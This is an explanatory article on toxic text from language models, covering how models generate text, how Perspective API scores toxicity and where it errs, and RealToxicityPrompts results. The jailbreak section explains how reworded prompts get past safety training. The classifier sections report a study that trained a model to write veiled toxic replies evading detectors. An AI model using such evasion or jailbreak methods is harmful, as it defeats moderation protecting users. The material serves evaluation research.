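# Toxic Output from Language Models and How Prompts Get Past Their Safety Training

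## How a language model answers a prompt, and what counts as toxic

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, where people insult and threaten each other and post instructions for doing damage. The models can therefore produce text like that too. To keep them civil and have them refuse dangerous requests, developers train them further on human judgments about which answers are better. This makes bad output rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Some still appears by accident in reply to ordinary prompts. The rest comes from prompts worded to get around the training, which are called jailbreaks.

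### Tokens and probabilities

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. According to Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens To Agents*, that list usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Models famously miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters.

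Most current chat models are decoder-only transformers. A transformer is a neural network that represents each token as a vector, a long row of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. In every layer, a calculation called attention scores how much one token bears on another and uses the scores to mix information between them. As a result, "bank" has a different vector after "river" than after "I deposited money at the". In a decoder-only transformer, a token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit.

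The probability of a whole text is then a product of next-token probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it. For a prompt x and a reply y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the product is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each factor depends on everything to the left of the token in question.

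A model might answer the prompt "My brother is" with the three tokens "a total idiot". In this example, with invented probabilities, "a" has probability 0.30 after the prompt, "total" has 0.02 after "a", and "idiot" has 0.25 after "a total", so the whole reply has probability 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0015. If the user types "My lovely brother is" instead, "a" may stay at 0.30, but "total" might drop to 0.01 and "idiot" to 0.05, which makes the same reply ten times less likely. The tokens the model has already picked also affect the probabilities of later ones. If the second token is "gifted" instead of "total", "idiot" becomes very unlikely as the third token and "musician" becomes likely, even though the prompt is the same.

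When a language model calculates the next token, it uses the tokens the user typed and the tokens it has already produced in the same way, so the opening words of a reply strongly influence the rest. Reasoning models first generate a long stretch of intermediate working, and their final answer depends on that working just as it depends on the prompt.

### Sampling

The network assigns each possible token a probability, and a separate rule chooses one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always chooses the most likely token. It gives the same output every time for a given prompt, and Barolo notes that this output tends to be dull and repetitive. Choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities fixes the repetition, but there are so many unlikely tokens that together they come up often enough to make the text incoherent.

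Most systems use something in between by adjusting a number called the temperature. The rule raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the least likely falls to about 0.02 at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 0.19 at temperature 2. Two other common rules exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

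One prompt has many possible replies, so a single reply doesn't show how often a model misbehaves. If a prompt leads to an offensive reply 3% of the time, a tester who draws one reply will probably miss the problem, while a tester who draws 25 has a 53% chance of getting at least one offensive reply. Researchers sample replies in different ways. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) drew 25 continuations for each prompt, using top-p sampling with p at 0.9. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) set the temperature to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, to keep chance out of their comparison of attacks. They then checked that their best attacks still worked at temperature 1.

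### Chat formatting and system prompts

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Lambert describes the chat template, the code that combines the messages into this sequence. It labels each message with a role, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies, and puts special marker tokens between messages. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the natural continuation is a reply. When the user writes again, the model receives the earlier messages again, followed by the new one.

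A third role, "system", is used only for the first message. Whoever runs the service writes this system prompt, and the user normally does not see it. It may give the date, correct a recurring fault or set a style of speaking. Lambert gives the example of a system prompt instructing the model to answer in the style of a pirate. In the formula, the system prompt is part of x, so it shifts the probability of every token that follows.

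The formula gives the system prompt no more authority than the user's message, so the model has to learn that priority in training. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company wants its models to rank instructions by source, with its own hard rules on top and developers and users below. It also concedes that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation that comes up in use.

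### How developers train a chat model

Training runs in stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in trillions of tokens of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on the same prediction task using examples of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same prompt, and further training makes the kind of response they prefer more likely.

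Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with a question about the capital of Germany, while a fine-tuned model would answer that it is Paris. A base model will also reproduce the patterns in its training text, including abuse.

RLHF is no longer the only kind of reinforcement learning used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists a kind that rewards answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. Training methods now differ a good deal between developers, and some train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one at the end.

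All of these stages change the probabilities of next tokens. None adds a separate component that inspects requests and blocks them. A chat model's refusal is text that training has made likely after certain kinds of prompts. Many finished products do have separate components, however. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it, which may include filters for inputs and outputs. The output of a model tested alone may therefore differ from what a customer gets.

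### Toxicity, hate speech and harmful compliance

Toxicity is a matter of wording and tone. Its exact meaning depends on the scoring tool, and much research uses the Perspective API, an automatic scorer for online comments. The API defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, such as "Only an idiot would ask that."

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another part of who they are. The remark about the idiot is not hate speech, since it has nothing to do with anyone's identity. "People of that religion make bad neighbours" is hate speech under this definition, even though it contains no swearword and could be said calmly.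 A tirade against a government is not, because the definition leaves out states and public officials. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, so researchers who count it have to pick one.

Harmful compliance means that a model gives real help with a request it was trained to refuse, whatever the tone of its answer. Wei and colleagues use the example of asking which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. A model that replies with a polite list of tools has complied with a request for help with vandalism. A request can also contain alarming words and still be harmless. Someone who asks how to kill a Windows process wants to close a program, and a model that declines has made the opposite mistake, over-refusal.

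OpenAI's rules for its models are much stricter about dangerous instructions than about abusive language. Neither users nor developers can lift the limits on helping someone make a bomb. But if a user asks the model to "roast" them, meaning to mock them without mercy, the model should generally comply, because the user's request outranks the rule against abuse. A good roast would presumably score high for toxicity even though it follows OpenAI's rules.

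Anyone can score a sentence for toxicity without knowing where it came from, but whether an answer counts as harmful compliance also depends on what the model's developers trained it to refuse, which varies between companies and versions. A base model has not been trained to refuse requests, so it can produce dangerous instructions without going against its training.

The categories overlap. A user may ask for a cruel message to send to a classmate, and a model that writes it has both complied with a request it should have refused and produced toxic text. But the two research traditions usually measure different things. Gehman and colleagues used sentence openings from web text as prompts, rather than requests. They had models without safety training continue each of the 100,000 openings for up to 20 tokens, then scored the continuations for toxicity. Wei and colleagues gave models with extensive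 safety training requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had treated as unsafe. They recorded whether the model refused or answered, but did not score the language of the answers.

A model that is easier to jailbreak does not necessarily use more toxic language, and there is some direct evidence that the two can move in opposite directions. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses the TrustLLM benchmark to compare models steered towards different emotions. The "joyful" models were much easier to jailbreak than neutral ones, yet they were less likely to produce toxic terms, even after a successful jailbreak. The "angry" models were both easier to jailbreak than neutral ones and more likely to produce toxic terms. TrustLLM measures toxicity only in jailbroken replies, because it assumes a model will otherwise refuse, so these results don't show how the same models talk in ordinary conversation.

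A low toxicity score for a jailbroken answer would be very little evidence about whether the answer is dangerous. The Perspective API, which scores toxicity, was trained on online comments from sites such as the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) warns that the API is unlikely to give meaningful scores for generated text that differs much from such comments in length, topic or style. A jailbroken answer consisting of a page of numbered instructions differs in all three.

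### What a jailbreak is

The rest of this discussion uses Wei and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak. An attacker takes a prompt P, which asks for something the model was trained to refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The jailbreak works if the model responds to P′ with an on-topic answer to P.

The original request has to be one that the model would refuse if asked directly, since otherwise there is nothing to get past. For the larger of their two test sets, Wei and colleagues kept only requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time, would answer when asked plainly. The answer also has to address the original request. If someone asks how to make a bomb and the model explains how to make a bath bomb, the attack has failed. The answer does not have to be accurate or useful, so confident but wrong instructions would still count as a successful jailbreak.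 This makes the definition somewhat weaker than that of harmful compliance, which requires real help.

The attackers in this study had no access to the model's weights or training data, and they could not edit the system prompt or earlier messages. They could only type into the chat and try again with different wording. The network therefore stays the same, and only x in the formula changes. Safety training has lowered the probability of a helpful answer given P, but the modified prompt P′ is a different sequence of tokens, with its own probabilities for everything that follows. A refusal that is nearly certain after P may be unlikely after P′.

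## How text is scored for toxicity

Testing language models for toxicity produces far more text than people can comfortably read. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University, has each model continue 1,000 sentence openings five times, which comes to 185,000 texts for the 37 models it covered in early 2023. Researchers therefore usually use a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories or gives them scores. The standard one since 2017 has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026, but much of the published research on toxic output relies on its scores.

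### From a comment to a score

Given a comment such as "You are an idiot", Perspective returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1. It can also return scores for narrower attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. The service receives only the text, with no information about who wrote it, who read it or what came before it, so "You are an idiot" gets the same score whether it is a joke between friends or an insult from a stranger. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words, and that its documentation doesn't mention this limit.

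The scores come from a neural network that learned from human ratings. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how Jigsaw collected those ratings. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower rated comments, some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. Training then adjusted the network to fit these labels. The version that Rieder and Skop describe turned each word into a vector and learned which combinations of vectors went with a toxic label. A later version covers 18 languages and learned from 38 million records.

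Researchers who use Perspective have to choose the score at which a comment counts as toxic. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual range for this threshold at 0.5 to 0.7, but mentions a study of ethnic insults on YouTube that used 0.9. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives 0.8 as a possible score for "You are an idiot". That score would make the comment toxic in most studies, but not with a threshold of 0.9. Even a stated threshold can be ambiguous. The paper on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from Gehman and colleagues, counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but the code released with it does not, as *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) points out.

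Perspective's published definition of a toxic comment is stricter than the rule its raters followed. Under the definition, a comment has to be both rude and likely to drive people away. The raters' instructions covered comments that were rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Raters could therefore give a toxic label to a rude comment that drives nobody away, such as an affectionate insult, or to a polite comment that does drive people away. In their 2026 paper, Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the network learned from labels that don't match the definition its users read. A more charitable reading is that the instructions treated rudeness as one of several ways to drive people away, but they never told raters to check for both conditions.

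It matters because rude posts often keep people on social media longer. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there.

### What a score of 0.9 means

According to the passage quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. On that reading, the score measures how many readers would object, not how bad the comment is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

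Jigsaw normalised the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. In most real collections the share is much smaller, so a text with a high score is less likely to be toxic than one with the same score in Jigsaw's dataset.

If a score of 0.9 is a calibrated probability in the half-toxic dataset, 90% of the texts with that score are toxic. Since toxic and harmless texts are equally common there, a toxic text is nine times as likely as a harmless one to score 0.9. Suppose another collection has 10,000 texts, of which 1%, or 100, are toxic. If 9% of the toxic texts and 1% of the harmless ones score 0.9, then 9 toxic texts and 99 harmless ones have that score, so only 9 out of 108, or about 8%, are toxic.

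For a score s and a collection in which a share π of the texts is toxic, the general formula is

P(toxic | s) = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of toxic texts and 90% of non-toxic texts. The share of the texts it flags that are actually toxic is then 8% when 1% of the collection is toxic, 50% when 10% is, and 90% when half is.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The score has to be calibrated in the half-toxic dataset, and Hartmann and colleagues say that Perspective's scores are not calibrated to any real-world quantity. The toxic and harmless texts in the new collection also have to resemble their counterparts in the old one, so that only the proportions differ. That is doubtful when the scores come from newspaper comments and the new collection was written by language models. Finally, the calculation treats every text as either toxic or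 harmless, although the score is supposed to reflect how many people object. The 8% is therefore an illustration and can't be used to correct published results.

The problem affects counts more than rankings. In the formula, a text with a higher score always has a higher probability of being toxic, whatever the share of toxic texts in the collection. Researchers can therefore sensibly use the scores to decide which of a million comments to read first, but treating every comment above 0.9 as toxic is much riskier.

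### Harmless text with high scores

Perspective has long given high scores to harmless sentences that name a group of people. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021), Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues report that it scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17. The training data is a likely cause, because a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity if the name appears mostly in insults.

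Jigsaw has described this problem in its own slides, where a "naively trained" model gives a toxicity score of 0.82 to the news that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today. Jigsaw added Wikipedia articles containing identity terms to the training data as examples of harmless text. It then measured progress by swapping 51 such terms in and out of template sentences. Rieder and Skop report that this approach works well for the selected terms, which people have to choose.

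*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective and four competing services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. Perspective handled neutral mentions of a group better than its competitors. In a sample of false alarms that the researchers read, such mentions accounted for 6% of Perspective's and 15% to 27% of the others'. In one test, Google's separate Natural Language API flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the statements were harmless.

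Perspective still had trouble with slurs used without hostility, which made up 23% of its false alarms in the sample. People often reclaim a slur aimed at their own group, or quote one to object to it. In an earlier academic test, Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of statements that denounce hate speech by quoting or referring to it, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. Another study found that the Twitter accounts of many prominent drag queens in the United States had higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists.

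Dialect also causes false alarms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used hate speech datasets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Human raters became less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect, so part of the bias came from the labels. These were academic classifiers, but *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Perspective on tweets, YouTube text and interviews. Speakers who used many African American English expressions got substantially higher toxicity scores than others who talked about nearly the same subject.

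Raters' views also influence the labels. In a 2022 study, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Jigsaw has not documented who Perspective's raters were, so outsiders can measure the bias in its scores but can't determine what caused it.

Scores can also be skewed for a whole language. Nogara and colleagues scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, then machine-translated them into English and scored them again. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. On average, a moderation system based on the scores would act against four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. The German model was probably faulty. A handful of values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all German scores, and no other language showed this pattern. The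 researchers ruled out umlauts as the cause, but couldn't identify the actual cause without access to the model.

### Hateful text with low scores

The opposite error, a low score for offensive text, is just as easy to produce. Ghosh and colleagues wrote a short sentence containing a common Hindi swearword in Latin letters, and Perspective scored it 0.10. With the equivalent English swearword, the sentence scored 0.97. In another of their tests, an Indian coinage that likens journalists to prostitutes scored 0.18, while the same insult in ordinary English words scored 0.71. Perspective did not yet list Hindi among its languages in 2021, but Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* now lists both Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 0.10 score may therefore be out of date, but it shows that a tool can give a confident-looking score to words that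 were rare in its training data.

Hateful text can also avoid offensive words. In 2023 this looked like a serious weakness of toxicity scoring, largely because of an experiment in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023). The researchers instructed GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to write toxic replies without toxic words, using devices such as sarcasm, euphemism and metaphor. One reply defended child labour in factories by saying it taught children valuable skills, and Perspective gave it a score of 0.03. Three human raters labelled each reply, and about 57% of the replies were toxic. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service each missed 96.69% of those.

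Wen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-13B, a smaller model, to write replies that were even harder to detect. The reward was higher for implicitly toxic replies than for openly toxic or harmless ones, and it fell when an existing classifier flagged the reply. After this training, that classifier missed 90% of the model's toxic replies, up from 64%, and Perspective missed 99.55%, up from 97.03%.

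These are worst-case figures, because the researchers were trying to fool the classifiers and the models are now old. The same study's best comparison for hateful text that hasn't been optimised to fool classifiers is ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups that mostly avoid slurs. Perspective missed 72% of the toxic statements in ToxiGen, and OpenAI's service missed 68%. Wen and colleagues call the performance of classifiers on older datasets such as ToxiGen "impressive", which is hard to reconcile with these miss rates.

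The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues also used ToxiGen. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements, so it apparently hadn't improved, though the two studies may have drawn different samples. OpenAI's service is listed as missing 33.2%, which would be a large improvement, but that figure is probably a mistake and the real improvement may be much smaller. The same table gives OpenAI's service an accuracy of 70.3%. On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements, that accuracy and the service's false alarm rate of 5.6% would imply that it missed about 54%. The figures for each of the other four services are consistent.

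Results on human-written text are not much better than on ToxiGen, which is partly synthetic. On SBIC, a collection of real posts that contain stereotypes and veiled insults, Perspective missed 55% of toxic posts and OpenAI's service missed 53%. Amazon's service had the highest overall accuracy and missed 25%.

Perspective did poorly on ToxiGen partly because of the threshold. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements, so its scores were low overall. Given a random hateful statement and a random harmless one, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore catch many more hateful statements but raise more false alarms. The usual threshold of 0.5 will miss most of the hate in a collection like this one.

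### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrains the network behind Perspective from time to time, which is reasonable because insults change and biased models need fixing. But the service has no public version number, and Jigsaw says it can't announce every update. A researcher who submits the same sentence two years apart may get different scores without knowing why.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts by rescoring all its prompts in February 2023. The dataset's creators had published Perspective scores for the same prompts in 2020. The number with a toxic score fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which Pozzobon and colleagues describe as a 49% drop, although the two counts give 46%. The change was even larger at the top of the scale. The creators had chosen 25,000 full sentences with scores of 0.75 or more, and only 5,228 remained in that range after rescoring.

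They then rescored the outputs of the 37 models in HELM, which had been running for only about six months. The benchmark's main toxicity measure, the share of a model's outputs that count as toxic, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% toxic outputs to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models moved past it. The least toxic models barely moved. In the crowded lower half of the table, the ranking depended partly on when each model had joined the benchmark.

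Research on making models less toxic has the same problem. Authors often copy their competitors' results from earlier papers and compute new scores only for their own method. Pozzobon and colleagues examined a paper that did this for a method called UDDIA. Rescoring lowered UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts) from 33.2% to 23.6%. Its competitors' scores fell as well, and UDDIA looked worse relative to them than it had in the original paper.

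Rescoring only the outputs creates another distortion. Studies often report results separately for toxic and harmless prompts. If they use old labels for the prompts and new scores for the outputs, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that would now score as harmless. Those prompts tend to produce milder continuations, which makes the language model look safer. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the toxicity figures rose again, especially for toxic prompts.

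They advise authors to publish the texts their models generate, along with the scoring date, and to rescore all the texts in a comparison at the same time.

### One tool as filter and judge

Some developers have also used Perspective to remove high-scoring text from their models' training data. Hartmann and colleagues list Google and DeepMind among them. If researchers then test the finished model with Perspective, the test can't reveal Perspective's mistakes.

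Perspective wrongly scores some harmless posts in African American English as toxic. A filter that relies on those scores removes thousands of these posts from the training data, so the model learns to write in that dialect less often. When researchers test the model with Perspective, they find fewer high scores and conclude that it has become safer, although part of what it lost was harmless. Perspective also wrongly gives low scores to veiled hate, so the filter leaves it in, the model learns to imitate it, and the imitations get low scores too. Both errors improve the model's test result, and only a test that doesn't rely on Perspective could reveal them.

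Researchers have also used Perspective scores to train classifiers and methods for reducing toxicity, then used Perspective to evaluate the results. A good result shows that the system has learned to match Perspective's scoring, so the evaluation is only as accurate as Perspective itself.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers and found 241 that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 use it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 critique it.

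The survey has limits. One author assigned all the categories by hand, mostly from short passages around each mention of Perspective. A language model checking the work agreed on the type of use in only 80.3% of cases, although the authors changed just three labels after reviewing the disagreements. They couldn't obtain 57 papers, and they found 12 of the 241 only by tracing citations, so they probably missed others. More importantly, a count of papers can't show how much the circular use of Perspective has distorted any given model. The authors concede that their case for this loop rests on qualitative evidence. They also note that Jigsaw published an unusual amount about its own failures, so the long list of criticisms doesn't show that Perspective was worse than competitors that disclosed less.

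### The shutdown and the replacements

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and says Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone toxicity tool. After that date, nobody will be able to get a Perspective score for a new model's output or check an old score by running the text again.

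Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues tried to preserve what they could of Perspective's scores. Between May and August 2026 they collected scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and released them with the date of each query. The archive contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, so users have to get those from the original datasets. It will be useful for comparing other classifiers with the last version of Perspective, but it can't provide scores for new texts.

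There are several possible replacements. Detoxify is an open-source classifier, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service like Perspective. Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models that screen prompts and outputs against a written policy. Researchers can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge the texts, or pay people to do it.

| Method | Can researchers keep the version fixed? | Who defines toxicity? | Languages |
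|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | No | Jigsaw | 18 |
| Detoxify | Yes, by keeping a copy | Jigsaw, through its training data | 7 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | No, the model behind the name can change | OpenAI, in 13 fixed categories | Needs testing for each language |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Yes, if they also keep the policy text | Whoever writes the policy | Needs testing for each language |
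| General-purpose model as judge | Only if the model stays available and they record its settings and prompt | Whoever writes the prompt | Needs testing for each language |
| Human raters | No, but they can record the instructions and who the raters were | The instructions and the raters' own views | Those the raters understand |

Detoxify is the closest substitute. It was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so its main weakness is that it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it gives high scores to swearing regardless of tone or intent. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* tested methods including Detoxify for bias against African American English and concluded that most are still biased. A researcher who switches to Detoxify can at least use the same copy for years, which keeps its errors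 consistent across studies.

Using OpenAI's endpoint would again make researchers depend on a single company. If OpenAI updates the model, researchers will have the same trouble comparing results as they had with Perspective. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest when its own language models are among those being tested.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let researchers state exactly what they want to detect. A study of hate speech can use a definition of hate speech instead of relying on a toxicity score that may measure something else. But two studies that use the same model with different policies measure different things, so each paper has to include its policy text. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier combines a citable, fixed version with a clear statement of what it measures. They compared the tools' features but did not test their accuracy.

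General-purpose models seem to be much better at recognising veiled hate. In 2023 experiments by Wen and colleagues, OpenAI's Davinci003 missed only 9% of the toxic statements in ToxiGen, while Perspective missed 72%. Davinci003 still missed 58% of the replies that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote to avoid detection. In a preliminary test, GPT-3.5-turbo recognised 68.8% of its own implicitly toxic replies. Current models are far more capable and would probably do better, but a model judging its own output may miss toxicity for the same reasons it produced it. It therefore makes sense to use a judge from a different developer and to check a sample of its decisions against human ratings.

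Human ratings of toxicity depend on who gives them. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. No neutral panel exists to settle such disagreements, and reading abuse for hours can harm raters. Hartmann and colleagues nevertheless recommend human labels for new evaluations wherever possible, and calibrated open-weight classifiers otherwise. They also want toxicity scores to reflect how much people agree. If six out of ten raters call a reply toxic, a study can report the 60% and say who the raters were, which is more informative than just labeling the reply "toxic".

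## How often ordinary prompts produce toxic text

RealToxicityPrompts, the set of sentence openings from Gehman and colleagues, is the best-known test of how often language models produce toxic text when users aren't trying to elicit it. When they tested GPT-3 in 2020, half of the openings that Perspective rated non-toxic led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Because a single toxic continuation was enough to count an opening, the share of GPT-3's output that was toxic could be much lower than half. The result is also a poor guide to today's chatbots.

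### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman and colleagues started with English sentences from web pages linked on Reddit. They dropped very short and very long sentences, scored the rest with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of its 0-to-1 toxicity scale. Toxic sentences are rare online, so a random sample would have contained few of them. They then cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half, used the first half as the prompt and scored the two halves separately.

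The prompts average about 12 tokens. The 21,744 prompts that scored 0.5 or more count as toxic, and 77,272 count as non-toxic. About 50,000 of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more, so roughly 28,000 toxic sentences must have openings that count as non-toxic. These openings make up more than a third of the non-toxic prompts. For example, "The new manager is nothing but a" contains no insult, but most writers would finish it with one.

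Perspective then scores the 25 short continuations of each prompt, and two measures summarise the results. If sᵢⱼ is the score of the j-th continuation of prompt i, and there are N prompts, then

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ max(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, …, sᵢ₂₅)

toxicity probability = (number of prompts for which max(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, …, sᵢ₂₅) ≥ 0.5) / N

Both formulas depend only on the worst continuation of each prompt. Suppose 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and one scores 0.6. The prompt adds 0.6 to the sum in the first formula and counts as a toxic case in the second, although its average score is only 0.07.

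### The 2020 results

Gehman and colleagues tested five models, including CTRL, whose style depends on a code at the start of the text, and CTRL-Wiki, which is CTRL with the code for Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
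| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| CTRL | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The models differ surprisingly little. Even the Wikipedia setting, which produced much milder text than the others without a prompt, came close to them when given a sentence from the web to continue.

The models produced toxic text even without a prompt. In 33% of batches of 25 unprompted outputs from GPT-2, at least one output was toxic. Most of the five models produced an output with a toxicity score above 0.9 within 1,000 unprompted outputs.

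Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led each of the five models to produce at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of", so the most likely next words were often rude.

All of these figures rely on Perspective, which the researchers checked by hand on two small samples. On 100 web documents, their judgments agreed with Perspective's 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. The drop isn't surprising, since GPT-2 is a small 2019 model whose output is often incoherent.

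False alarms have a large effect on a measure that takes the worst of 25 scores, because a single one is enough to count a prompt as producing toxic text. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, independently of each other, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a toxicity probability of 22%.

### From 25 tries to one

GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 after non-toxic prompts doesn't tell a user how likely the next output is to be toxic. If every prompt had the same chance q of producing a toxic continuation on each try, the chance of at least one in 25 independent tries would be

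1 − (1 − q)²⁵

Setting this equal to 0.48 gives q = 1 − 0.52^(1/25), or about 2.6%. On that assumption, roughly one continuation in 39 was toxic.

Some prompts are far more likely than others to produce toxic text, so 2.6% is a minimum for the average rate. A prompt counts once toward the toxicity probability however many of its 25 continuations are toxic, so additional toxic continuations raise only the average rate. In the extreme case, 48% of prompts would always produce toxic text and the other 52% never would, which would keep the toxicity probability at 0.48 but raise the average rate to 48%. GPT-2's true average rate must be between 2.6% and 48%, and the two published measures don't narrow that range. For GPT-3, the minimum is 2.7% after non-toxic prompts and 7.8% after toxic ones.

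The number of continuations drawn per prompt matters just as much. If q, the chance that a single continuation is toxic, were 2.6% for every prompt, the toxicity probability would be 23% with 10 continuations and 93% with 100. Studies that draw different numbers of continuations can therefore report very different figures for the same model.

### Prompt toxicity and model size

Later research confirmed that the prompt strongly influences how toxic the output is. Du, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *GLaM*, tested a family of Google models on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations. The original human-written endings were slightly less toxic after more toxic prompts, because the offensive part of a sentence in this dataset is usually in only one half. Du and colleagues connect the models'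 behaviour to a general tendency to follow prompts too closely, for example by repeating phrases from them.

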